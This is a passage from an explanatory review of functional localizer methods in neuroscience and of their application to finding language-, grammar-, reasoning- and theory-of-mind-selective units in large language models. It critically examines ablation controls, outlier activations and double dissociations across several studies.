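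A localizer contrast finds a brain area, and later comparisons are needed for evidence about its function. In 1998, Epstein and Kanwisher found an area that responded more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. They then measured the same voxels while people looked at furnished rooms, the same rooms empty, and the furniture alone. Empty rooms produced as strong a response as furnished ones, so the response seemed to depend on the layout of the space rather than the number of objects.

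In *A critique of functional localisers*, Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006) argued that separate localizer scans can be unnecessary and can give a biased picture of functional anatomy. They preferred factorial designs, which test every combination of two or more factors. For example, an experiment might show faces and objects, each during an easy and a difficult task. Comparing faces with objects then serves as the localizer, and the researcher looks for effects of the task in the voxels it picks out.

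In *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, a reply to Saxe and colleagues, Friston and Henson (2006) object to functional localizers. They accept that brains differ, and say that this was never in dispute. They argue that researchers can analyse individuals separately without a localizer scan, and can restrict any analysis to a small volume to gain statistical power. Their more fundamental objection is that a localizer can only reveal "the functional selectivity of functionally selective voxels". A researcher who examines only the selected region will miss any other parts of the brain that respond in the same way. Averaging over a region can also hide differences within it.

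Their most important objection for language models is that the regions a localizer selects can depend on the task. For example, a contrast between faces and objects may pick out different regions in a memory task than in passive viewing. If the localizer uses one task and the main experiment another, the researcher can't separate a region's preference for faces from the task's effect on that preference. Saxe and colleagues reply that researchers can combine several localizers with whole-brain analyses, and that a full factorial design uses scanning time on conditions nobody is interested in. Whole-brain analyses address the worry about neglecting other regions, but a localizer that uses a single task still can't show whether it would select the same regions in another.

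Localizers are still in use, though Friston and Henson expected them to disappear. In *Subject-specific Functional ROIs Enhance Reliability in Language FMRI*, Kube, Thomas and colleagues (2025) tested a German version of a language task on 24 volunteers, with the aim of using it to plan brain surgery.

### From voxels to units

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) applied the language localizer to 18 language models with up to 13 billion parameters. A unit in this study is one coordinate of the residual stream after one block. The procedure has five steps.

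1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, taken from the brain studies. Cut every input to at most 12 tokens.
2. Record the residual stream at the last token after every block. A model with 32 blocks and 4,096 coordinates has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units.
3. Take the absolute value of each activation, so that −1.2 counts as the same strength of response as 1.2.
4. For each unit, compare the 240 values for sentences with the 240 values for non-words using Welch's t-test.
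5. Rank all the units by $t$ and keep the top 1%, which is 1,310 units in this model.

With $\bar{x}$ for a unit's mean activation on a set, $s$ for the standard deviation and $n$ for the number of inputs, Welch's statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{sent}} - \bar{x}_{\text{non}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_{\text{sent}}^2}{n_{\text{sent}}} + \dfrac{s_{\text{non}}^2}{n_{\text{non}}}}}$$

Suppose a unit has a mean of 1.2 on sentences and 0.8 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on both. The difference in means is 0.4, the denominator of $t$ is $\sqrt{0.16/240 + 0.16/240} \approx 0.0365$, and $t$ is about 10.95.

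The $t$ statistic depends on how consistent a unit's activations are as well as on the size of the difference in means. A unit with means of 12 and 8 and standard deviations of 6 has a difference ten times as large, but its $t$ is only about 7.3, so it ranks lower. A unit with a difference of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.04 reaches about 13.7 and ranks higher than both. A high rank therefore doesn't mean that the unit's activation differs much between sentences and non-words, or that the difference is large enough to affect later blocks.

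Using absolute values also has a drawback. A unit that is always close to 1 on sentences and close to −1 on non-words separates the two sets perfectly, but its magnitude is the same on both, so its $t$ is near zero. The localizer would not select it, although a linear probe could easily use it.

The procedure also selects a fixed 1% of units, so it returns 1,310 units even from a network in which no unit prefers sentences. The selected units in such a network would have $t$ values above about 2.3 by chance alone. Selecting a set of units is therefore no evidence of specialisation. Researchers need to show that the units' $t$ values are much higher than chance would produce, that the same units are selected with new stimuli, or that removing them has a distinctive effect.

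The 1,310 units may also overlap in what they represent. Because blocks only add to the residual stream, a coordinate that is selective for sentences after block 10 will often still be selective for them after block 11, and it then counts as two units.

Cutting the inputs to 12 tokens may create a confound. Tokenizers usually split an invented word into several pieces, so 12 tokens will often cover only the first few non-words, and the recorded state may belong to a fragment. Most common words are single tokens, so the cut removes little of a sentence. Some of the selected units may therefore respond to whole words rather than fragments, whether or not the words form a sentence.

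### What the selected units respond to

AlKhamissi and colleagues next recorded the selected units' responses to new inputs in four conditions. Two repeat the localizer with different sentences and non-words. To separate words from structure, the other two use scrambled sentences, which have real words without grammar, and jabberwocky sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the content words with invented ones such as "pront" and "blay". In the human language network, sentences produce the strongest response and non-words the weakest, with the other two conditions in between.

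The selected units showed a similar pattern on average over ten models, and randomly chosen units did not. A stronger response to new sentences than to new non-words shows that the selection generalizes to other stimuli of the same type. The mixed conditions are more informative because they were not used to select the units. If the units only detected whole words, scrambled sentences should produce as strong a response as real ones.

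However, this pattern doesn't establish what the units do. Units that respond to how familiar or predictable a text is could show the same gradient, because scrambled and jabberwocky sentences each share some properties with ordinary text. The selected units responded less to arithmetic equations and C++ code than to natural language, which is some evidence against this explanation, since code is often highly predictable.

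### Removing the language units

To test whether models need the selected units, AlKhamissi and colleagues set those units to zero in ten models and measured performance on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which test grammar, and GLUE, which tests language understanding more broadly. They removed the top 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 or 1% of units. As a comparison, they removed the same number of random units from the rest of the model. The table gives average scores over the three benchmarks, in per cent.

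| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% removed | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 69.2 | 61.0 | 49.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 74.8 | 54.2 | 41.5 | 72.7 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 77.7 | 54.9 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.4 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
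| Mistral 7B | 76.0 | 64.3 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 69.6 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 69.1 |

Removing the top 1% of units lowers the score by about 28.5 points on average, compared with 2.4 points for random units. The effect has the same direction in every model, which is unusual in this field.

The effect varies widely across models when researchers remove fewer units. Removing the top 0.125% lowers the score by 24 points in Gemma 2B (46 units) but by less than 2 in Llama 3.1 8B (163 units). Llama 2 13B's score drops fairly little under the smallest ablation, but its drop at 1% is the largest of all. The same percentage evidently doesn't pick out equally important sets of units in different models.

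Some models lost their grammatical ability almost completely. On BLiMP, where the task is to pick the better of two sentences and guessing scores 50%, Gemma 2B fell from 81.1% to 51.6% without its top 1% of units. GPT-2 XL still scored 74.9%. Within GLUE, scores fell much more for judging grammaticality and sentiment than for two tasks about whether one statement follows from another. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that those two tasks rely on units that aren't specific to language. The models may also have been doing little better than guessing on them to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

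The damage went well beyond grammar. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B still completed the phrase after random ablation, but repeated "fool" without its top 1% of language units. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model in this state can't do any task presented in words. The result is good evidence that the models depend on these units, but it doesn't show that the units are specific to language. Random units may also be too weak a control if the selected ones have unusually large activations.

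### Reasoning and theory of mind

Brain researchers have localizers for other networks, and AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted two of them. The multiple demand network responds more to difficult tasks than to easy ones. To look for a counterpart in models, they contrasted 100 sums with numbers between 100 and 200 against 100 sums with numbers up to 20. The theory of mind network responds when people think about what others believe. Its localizer contrasts ten stories about a character's false belief against ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign, which also misrepresents the world but involves no belief. For both localizers, AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens instead of using only the last token.

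The results for reasoning are weak. AlKhamissi and colleagues expected that ablating the selected units would lower scores more on harder maths questions, and they report this pattern in three of ten models. Their detailed scores don't clearly show it. Phi-3.5 Mini, one of the three, lost 14 points on the easiest questions and under 5 on the hardest. This could be a floor effect, because the intact model scored only 32% on the hardest questions, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. Ablating the selected units lowered Phi's overall score from 40% to 32%, while ablating random units did no harm. But in Qwen2.5 3B, ablating random units did as much damage as ablating the selected ones.

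For theory of mind, they used short stories in which someone moves an object. The question is where a character will look for it. The right answer is the old location if the character was away during the move, and the new location if the character saw it. The table gives percentage accuracy on both types of question after removing 1% of units.

| Model | False belief: intact | Selected removed | Random removed | True belief: intact | Selected removed | Random removed |
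|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 65 | 77 | 75 | 75 | 68 |
| Mistral 7B | 79 | 64 | 70 | 66 | 62 | 68 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 51 | 18 | 18 | 86 | 98 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82 | 77 | 47 | 59 | 57 | 60 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the selected units hurt performance on false beliefs more than removing random ones did and didn't affect performance on true beliefs, as one would hope. Phi's results show why both types of question are necessary. It became much worse at false beliefs and better at true ones, as happens when a model simply names the object's new location more often. Removing random units had the same effect. In Qwen2.5 3B, removing random units was far more harmful than removing the selected ones.

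The small number of stories could explain much of the inconsistency. With ten inputs in each set, the example unit with means of 1.2 and 0.8 would have an expected $t$ of only about 2.24. In a network where no unit had a preference, the top 1% of units would still have $t$ values above roughly 2.55, so noise could easily keep a selective unit out of the set. Ten stories are enough for the brain, but researchers know roughly where in the brain to look. The mixed results are therefore weak evidence that the models lack specialised units for thinking about beliefs. AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested each ability with only one benchmark.

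### Units for particular grammatical rules

Sentences differ from non-words in nearly every feature of language. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, used a much narrower contrast. They used sentence pairs from BLiMP, which contains 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. The two sentences in a pair are almost identical, but one breaks a rule, as in "She bought this lamp" and "She bought this lamps". For each phenomenon, they followed the steps of AlKhamissi and colleagues to look for units with larger activations on the grammatical sentences, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

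They first checked whether the selection was stable by splitting the pairs for each phenomenon in half, selecting the top 1% of units using each half, and counting how many units the two sets shared. The average overlap ranged from 63 to 95% across phenomena, whereas two random sets would share about 1%. In Mistral 7B, that means at least several hundred shared units, compared with about 13 for random sets.

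Kryvosheieva and colleagues also split grammatical sentences at random into two groups, labelled one "grammatical" and the other "ungrammatical", and repeated the selection. The overlap dropped to 1.03%, so the method doesn't keep choosing the same units regardless of the contrast. But because BLiMP's sentences come from templates, a unit could still respond to some regular difference between the two halves of the pairs that has nothing to do with grammar. Selection using other collections of sentences, built in different ways, provides better evidence, because it picked some of the same units for the same phenomena significantly more often than chance.

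To test whether the models need these units, the researchers selected them using half the pairs, set them to zero and tested the models on the other half. This follows the advice of Saxe and colleagues to use independent data. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units.

The loss varied widely between models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, while DeepSeek lost 0.76. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss is about 3.9 points. The difference between removing selected units and removing random ones also narrowed in two variants. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed 5% of units, the loss was 15.17 points for selected units and 12.72 for random ones. When they replaced activations with an average instead of zero, the losses were 7.88 and 5.82 points. They found no significant relationship between how consistently units were selected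 for a phenomenon and how much harm removing them did. A localizer can therefore reliably pick out units whose removal does little harm.

### Do different rules share units?

Localizing each phenomenon separately also shows which rules involve the same parts of a model. Linguists group the 67 phenomena into 12 categories, but a model may not group them the same way. If a model had a general grammar module, many of the same units should be in the top 1% for every phenomenon. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67, and the most general one, in Gemma, was there for 52.

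Sharing was clearest among types of agreement, where the form of one word depends on another. Phenomena involving determiners and nouns ("this lamp", "these lamps") shared 68.91% of their units on average. The figure was 40.29% for subjects and verbs ("the dog barks") and 23.10% for pronouns such as "herself" and the words they refer to. Phenomena in most other categories shared far fewer units. Two phenomena involving quantifiers, for example, shared only about 2% on average, although the units selected for each were consistent.

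The highest overlap, 86.05%, was between two versions of the rule that determiners and nouns must agree. In one version the noun changes between the two sentences of a pair ("this lamp", "this lamps"), and in the other the determiner changes ("these lamps", "this lamps"). If the units only tracked the form of the noun, the second version shouldn't select them, because the noun stays the same. The high overlap suggests that the units respond to whether the two words agree.

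The overlap between the three types of agreement was lower, at 15 to 23%, but still higher than the 6 to 8% overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for the models, but another of their controls makes this less certain. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning without breaking any rule. The units selected by this contrast overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%, slightly less than the types of agreement overlapped with each other but well above their overlap with other grammatical phenomena. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to unexpected words in general.

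Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the analysis in other languages using only Gemma. Agreement phenomena again shared units within Russian and within Chinese, though not in every category. The overlap between languages was much smaller, at 9.99% for Russian and English and 2.22% for Chinese and English. They also compared units for subject–verb agreement in 57 languages and found that languages with more similar syntax share more of these units. In a larger set of 90 languages, Czech and Serbo-Croatian had the highest overlap, at 71.84%. Closely related languages also tend to share vocabulary, and the correlation alone can't separate the effect of shared vocabulary from that of shared grammar.

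### Other activation signatures

A contrast with a t-test is only one way to describe what a unit responds to. In 2024, Tang and colleagues looked for language-specific neurons, which are active mainly in one human language. They counted how often each feed-forward neuron has a positive activation in each language. With $p_k$ for that proportion in language $k$, they rescaled the proportions to sum to one and computed their entropy:

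$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{k'} p_{k'}}$$

A neuron that is active on 40% of French tokens, 5% of English tokens and 5% of Chinese tokens has rescaled values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and an entropy of about 0.64. A neuron that is equally active in all three languages has the maximum entropy, about 1.10, so low entropy marks a language-specific neuron. A neuron active on only 4%, 0.5% and 0.5% of tokens has the same entropy as the first, so Tang and colleagues also required a neuron to be active often enough in at least one language.

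Skill neurons, which Xiaozhi Wang and colleagues described in 2022, are neurons whose activations predict the answer to a particular task. For a task with two labels, such as positive and negative reviews, the researchers first trained a prompt for the model, a short series of vectors placed before the text. They recorded each feed-forward neuron's activation on these vectors and used the average as a threshold. An activation above the threshold counts as a prediction that the review is positive. If a neuron's activation exceeds the threshold for 90 of 100 positive reviews and 20 of 100 negative ones, the neuron is right in 170 of 200 cases, or 85%. A neuron with the opposite pattern is right in 15% of cases but is just as informative, so the score is the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy.

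The syntactic selectivity index is closer to the localizer. According to Kryvosheieva and colleagues, Duan and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to measure how strongly a unit distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for one phenomenon relative to others. A unit that responds equally to every kind of grammatical error could score highly on a localizer for subject–verb agreement but would have a low selectivity index for agreement.

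| Signature | Inputs compared | What the score uses | A high-ranking unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language localizer | Sentences and non-words | Size and consistency of the activation difference | Responds more strongly to sentences |
| Language-specific neuron | Texts in several languages | How often the neuron is active | Is active mainly in one language |
| Skill neuron | Labelled examples of a task | Accuracy of a threshold on the activation | Predicts the label |
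| Syntactic selectivity index | Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, for many rules | Activation difference for one rule relative to others | Responds to breaches of one rule |

The similar terms "language unit" and "language-specific neuron" describe different properties. A neuron that responds strongly to sentences in every language and weakly to non-words would be an ideal language unit for AlKhamissi and colleagues. But its activation would have close to the maximum entropy across languages, so it would be among the last that Tang and colleagues would call language-specific. The English localizer can't distinguish this neuron from one that responds only to English. If the two methods select different units, that is therefore no reason to doubt either method.

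Selecting skill neurons is similar to probing, because each neuron's score is the accuracy of a classifier that reads that neuron alone. A high score therefore shows only that the label can be predicted from the neuron's activation.

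## Whether the selected units do the work

When AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed the 1% of units that preferred sentences most consistently, language scores fell sharply in all ten models they tested. Concluding that these units are the model's language network takes an argument:

1. Certain units respond more strongly to sentences than to non-words.
2. Setting those units to zero impairs the model on language tasks.
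3. Setting the same number of random units to zero impairs it much less.
4. Therefore, those units carry out the model's language processing.

The first three statements can be true while the fourth is false. The conclusion also requires that zeroing the selected units does harm because the model loses the information they carry about the input, and that zeroing disturbs the random units just as much. The damage should be greater for language than for other abilities. Finally, the conclusion assumes that any part whose loss impairs a function also performs that function, which isn't true of every system.

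### Selectivity on new data

The first statement is the easiest to check, if researchers measure the response on inputs they didn't use for selection. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) audited several claimed parallels between brains and language models in 17 open-weight models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In one representative model, the researchers looked for neurons selective for single concepts. On the data used for selection, mean activations with and without the concept differed by about six standard deviations. On new data the gap shrank to about two, and several concepts did worse than a baseline of pseudo-concepts.

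The language localizer passes this test, because its units also responded more strongly to new sentences than to new non-words. But a selection rule limits what kinds of unit researchers can find. Wu and colleagues gave models the numbers 1 to 40 and ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the number. The activations of all the top neurons rose or fell steadily as the number increased. When they ranked neurons by how well a curve that could also bend fit their activations, they found neurons in every model that responded most to some intermediate number, as number neurons in animals do. A localizer that ranks units by how much more active they are on sentences can likewise miss units that respond to language in other ways.

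### Units with very large activations

Hanna and colleagues argue that outlier units could explain the ablation results more simply. Language models contain a few units with activations up to 20 times larger than those of other units in the same layer. Models depend on these outliers so heavily that storing their values less precisely can severely harm performance. If a localizer selects some of them, zeroing the selected units would damage performance on any task, so a drop on language tests wouldn't be evidence of a language network.

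The table compares an ordinary unit with one whose activations are all 50 times larger, using 240 inputs of each kind.

| | Ordinary unit | Large unit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean on sentences | 1.2 | 60 |
| Mean on non-words | 0.8 | 40 |
| Standard deviation | 0.4 | 20 |
| Welch's $t$ | 10.95 | 10.95 |
| Average change on sentences if set to zero | 1.2 | 60 |
| Average change on sentences if set to the mean over both sets | 0.2 | 10 |

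The localizer ranks the two units equally, but zeroing the large one removes fifty times as much from the residual stream.

Some of the harm could come through normalisation. Suppose the stream has 4,096 coordinates, and all except the unit being zeroed have a size of 1. With the ordinary unit at 1.2, the stream's length is about 64, and zeroing the unit hardly changes it. With the large unit at 60, the length is about 87.7, and zeroing the unit reduces it to 64. Normalisation scales the stream to a standard length, so the next block then receives every other coordinate about 37% larger than usual. This would disturb the model both when it parses a sentence and when it adds two numbers.

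Random units are a poor control for outlier coordinates, which may well stay large through many blocks. If one coordinate is an outlier throughout a 32-block model, it counts as 32 of the model's 131,072 units. A random 1% of units has only about a 28% chance of including any of those 32, whereas a localizer could select them all. AlKhamissi and colleagues also drew their random units from outside the selected set, so the control couldn't include any outlier that the localizer had selected.

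Hanna and colleagues overstate one part of the objection when they say that methods based on activation differences tend to find outliers because these units have large activations in general. That would be true of a ranking by the raw difference in means, but $t$ divides the difference by a measure of spread, so large activations alone give a unit no advantage. An outlier also has to respond consistently. Still, the objection requires only a few outliers among more than a thousand selected units. If the set selected in Gemma 2B contained outliers and the set in Llama 3.1 8B didn't, that would also help to explain why removing the top 0.125% of units did so much more damage to Gemma.

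Zeroing is a problem even without outliers. On an average sentence, it lowers the ordinary unit's activation by 1.2, but only 0.2 of this is a departure from the unit's mean over both sets. The other 1.0 is the mean itself, a constant present for sentences and non-words alike, and later blocks may depend on it for reasons unrelated to language. Replacing each unit's activation with its mean would preserve that constant.

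Hanna and colleagues make a similar criticism of a 2024 study in which Zhang and colleagues identified a "core linguistic region" among a model's weights. Setting those weights to zero harmed performance in many languages, but Zhang and colleagues didn't check whether it harmed language selectively.

### What shuffled labels and mean ablation can settle

Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran their control with randomly assigned labels partly to check that the method wasn't selecting the same outlier units whatever the contrast. If it were, the units selected from two halves of the data would still have overlapped heavily, but the overlap fell to about chance.

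The large unit in the table would pass this control. With random labels, its two means would be almost equal, so the localizer would probably not select it, but with the real labels it would still have a $t$ of 10.95. The control therefore shows that the selection depends on the contrast, but not that zeroing the selected units is a fair test of what they do.

Mean ablation could be a fairer test, depending on which mean the researchers use. Kryvosheieva and colleagues wanted to give each unit the value it typically takes on grammatical sentences, but they describe the mean as an average over all units in all layers, which suggests a single value for the whole model. In five of their seven models, mean activations were on the order of 0.0001 or less. Setting a unit to such a value is practically the same as setting it to zero, and in those five models the losses from the two methods correlated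 at 0.988 or higher. An outlier unit would be disturbed just as much either way, so for most of the models this control doesn't answer the objection.

The methods differed more in Gemma and GPT-2 XL, where the correlations were 0.766 and 0.541. Averaged over all seven models, removing random units lowered scores by about 4 points more with mean ablation than with zero ablation. If the two methods lowered scores about equally in the five models with near-zero means, the whole difference came from Gemma and GPT-2 XL, which lost an average of roughly 14.5 more points each with mean ablation. Random units have no special connection to grammar, so a loss of that size would have to come from the disturbance itself.

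The number of units removed also matters.

| Share of units removed | Loss, selected units | Loss, random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

The loss from removing random units rises more than sevenfold when the share removed increases from 1% to 5%. Outliers could explain this, because a random 5% of units has about an 81% chance of including the persistent outlier in the 32-block example. But removing 5% of a network's units may do serious damage even if the network has no outliers.

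Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that disabling the selected units consistently hurts performance more, on average, than disabling random ones, which is some evidence that the selected units matter for grammar. But they tested each set on held-out sentences for the same grammatical rule, so the results can't show whether the damage was specific to that rule. A better experiment would compare the selected units with others that have equally large activations, replace each activation with that unit's own mean, and include tasks unrelated to the rule.

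### Localizers for reasoning and theory of mind

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on abilities for which the original results had been mixed. Two of its authors, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf, also worked on the original study. The new study covers 11 language models and five vision-language models, which also accept images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters.

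They again contrasted false beliefs with outdated photographs, and hard sums with easy ones. For each localizer, they separately set the top 1%, the bottom 1% and a random 1% of units to zero, with 15 random draws per model. They then tested the models on three sets of theory of mind questions and three sets of mainly mathematical ones, two of which included images.

Removing the top units did not lower performance significantly more than removing the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, removing the bottom units lowered performance significantly more than removing either the top or the random ones.

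The way the units were ranked may explain that last result. Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as the least active for the task. But if they ranked units by $t$, as in the original procedure, the bottom units are those that respond more strongly to easy sums than to hard ones. Such units could easily matter for mathematics, which would make them a poor control.

The tests also had limited power. With 11 models, a paired t-test reaches significance only if the average difference is at least 0.67 times the standard deviation of that difference across models. With the five vision-language models, the average must be at least 1.24 times the standard deviation. The tests could therefore fail to detect a moderate effect that varied between models.

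Low power can't explain the cross-task result as easily. On all three theory of mind benchmarks, removing the units selected with sums hurt performance more than removing the units selected with stories about beliefs. The arithmetic localizer is meant to select a counterpart to the brain's multiple demand network, which supports many kinds of difficult task, so it would be reasonable to expect some effect on belief questions. But if the belief localizer had found the units that models use to reason about beliefs, removing those units should have hurt performance more.

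One possible reason is that the belief localizer selected many units by chance, because it had only ten stories of each kind. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using more varied inputs. For arithmetic, they propose adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks. For theory of mind, they propose adding 48 pairs of stories with and without a character in pain, and keeping only the units that both contrasts select. They also suggest searching inside the blocks as well as at their outputs.

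They didn't repeat the language experiments, so their results don't refute the original finding about language units. But the results show that contrasts that work in the brain may not find the corresponding units in a model.

### Chinese and English neurons in 17 models

Neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation as evidence that two functions depend on different parts of the brain. In a double dissociation, damage to one part impairs the first function more than the second, and damage to another part does the reverse. Finding both patterns helps rule out one task being more sensitive to damage as the explanation.

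Wu and colleagues looked for a double dissociation between Chinese and English. They ranked neurons for each language by the average size of the activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss (prediction error), which estimates how much zeroing the neuron would affect the model's predictions. They then zeroed the top-ranked neurons for one language and measured how much the loss rose on new sentences in both languages.

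Let $D(A, T)$ be the increase in loss on language $T$ after removing the neurons for language $A$. The selectivity of each set is

$$s_{\text{zh}} = D(\text{zh},\text{zh}) - D(\text{zh},\text{en}), \qquad s_{\text{en}} = D(\text{en},\text{en}) - D(\text{en},\text{zh})$$

A full double dissociation requires both values to be significantly positive. The interaction requires only that their sum is.

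| Model | Chinese selectivity | English selectivity | Interaction | Full double dissociation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +2.8 | +3.7 | +6.5 | Yes |
| Ministral-8B | +6.8 | +1.1 | +7.9 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.8 | −0.7 | +9.1 | No |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +8.8 | −4.2 | +4.6 | No |

Chinese selectivity was significantly positive in all 17 models, but English selectivity was significantly positive in only five, so only those five had a full double dissociation. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the "English" neurons damaged Chinese more than English, although the difference wasn't significant. The interaction was still positive in all 17 models.

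Suppose Chinese predictions are more fragile, so any damage raises the loss on Chinese by an extra 3. This increases $s_{\text{zh}}$ by 3 and reduces $s_{\text{en}}$ by 3, but leaves their sum, the interaction, unchanged. A difference in fragility could therefore hide a real specialisation for English in the individual scores. Wu and colleagues compared their ablations with random ones of the same size, but random damage may not reveal all of the difference. The interaction is therefore better evidence of some specialisation than the count of five suggests. It still doesn't show two separate sets of neurons, because a strong effect in one language alone can produce it.

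Wu and colleagues also ranked neurons by how much more active they were in one language than in the other, which is closer to what a localizer does. With this ranking, Chinese selectivity was significant in seven of the nine models where they tried both rankings, and English selectivity was also significant in seven, so at least five models had both. Which language seems to have its own neurons therefore depends on whether neurons are ranked by activity or by influence.

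The audit by Wu and colleagues has its own weaknesses, since it used zero ablation and only 12 new sentences per language for each model. In an example from Llama-3.1-8B, removing the Chinese neurons raised the average surprisal per token (the negative log of the token's probability) by 10.7 nats for a Chinese sentence, compared with 0.5 for an English one. An increase of 10.7 nats makes a token about 44,000 times less probable. The damage is clearly selective, but it is so large that the ablation may have broken the model's processing of Chinese instead of removing one identifiable function.

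### A processor with no Donkey Kong transistor

Even a clean and selective effect can lead researchers to the wrong description of a part. This is hard to demonstrate in language models, because nobody knows the right description. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles whose workings engineers understand completely. They simulated the state of each of its 3,510 transistors as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

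They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. By the logic of lesion studies, a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong would be specialized for that game.

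Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and one game may need an operation that the other two don't use while starting up. The transistor does affect Donkey Kong, but its function isn't specific to that game.

Selective responses were misleading too. A few transistors had switching rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed. Jonas and Kording present five transistors, none of which has a direct role in setting that brightness, and suspect that the pattern reflects differences between stages of the game. A researcher who found both a selective response and a selective lesion effect in one transistor would have the kind of evidence that localizer studies collect, but could still be wrong about the transistor's function.

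Testing only three games makes this mistake more likely. Suppose one game in three needs a certain transistor. If researchers choose three games at random, there is a 44% chance that exactly one of them needs it, and the transistor will look specific to that game. With 46 games the chance is practically zero. Jonas and Kording also point out that lesions would be easier to interpret if the chip could perform a single operation over and over.

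The comparison with a language model is limited. The instructions that make Donkey Kong different from Pitfall are in the game's program, not the processor, so the chip couldn't have had a transistor devoted to Donkey Kong. A language model's learned abilities are in its weights, and training could in principle dedicate some units to one of them. The study therefore shows that the inference can fail, but not that language models lack specialised units.

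### Selecting neurons by their effect

The best evidence for specialised neurons comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which changes both how neurons are selected and how they are tested. Han, Andreas and colleagues examined six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

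Each task consists of pairs of similar inputs with different answers, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". Han and colleagues used attribution patching to score every feed-forward neuron by the estimated effect of swapping its activation between the two inputs. A neuron that distinguishes "keys" from "key" but doesn't affect the choice between "are" and "is" gets a low score, whereas a localizer could rank it highly.

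They selected the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested the model on each of the other 45 tasks. During the test, they replaced those neurons' activations with the values from the alternative version of the test input rather than setting them to zero, for the reasons Hanna and colleagues give.

| Domain of the selected neurons | Accuracy drop, other tasks in the domain | Accuracy drop, tasks in other domains |
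|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Averaged over all pairs of tasks, the drop was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. The within-domain average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs, but the same pattern holds in every domain and every model. In the texts Han and colleagues inspected, removing language neurons caused grammatical errors but left most of the reasoning intact, while removing neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

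The replacement method could produce part of this contrast by itself. Neurons selected for addition may have nearly the same activation on "keys" and "key", so swapping the two values would change almost nothing, even if the model's grammar depends on those neurons. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with mean and zero ablation, and report similar results. These results also suggest that zeroing does not always cause general damage, at least for small sets of feed-forward neurons selected this way.

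Tasks in the same domain also resemble each other in ways that have little to do with reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a prompt format, and most of the formal tasks have numbers as answers. Han and colleagues measured each neuron's effect at the last token before the answer, so some neurons may help produce a certain type of answer without contributing to the reasoning behind it.

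They have some evidence against this kind of explanation. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed a division between language and everything else, but not between the three kinds of reasoning. Similarity between the prompts also didn't fully explain the overlap between tasks. Neither check directly rules out that similar answers had an effect. Testing the same reasoning with different types of answer would help separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the answer type. For example, one version could ask for the result of a sum and another could ask whether a given result is correct.

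## Neurons, directions and learned features as the thing to be located

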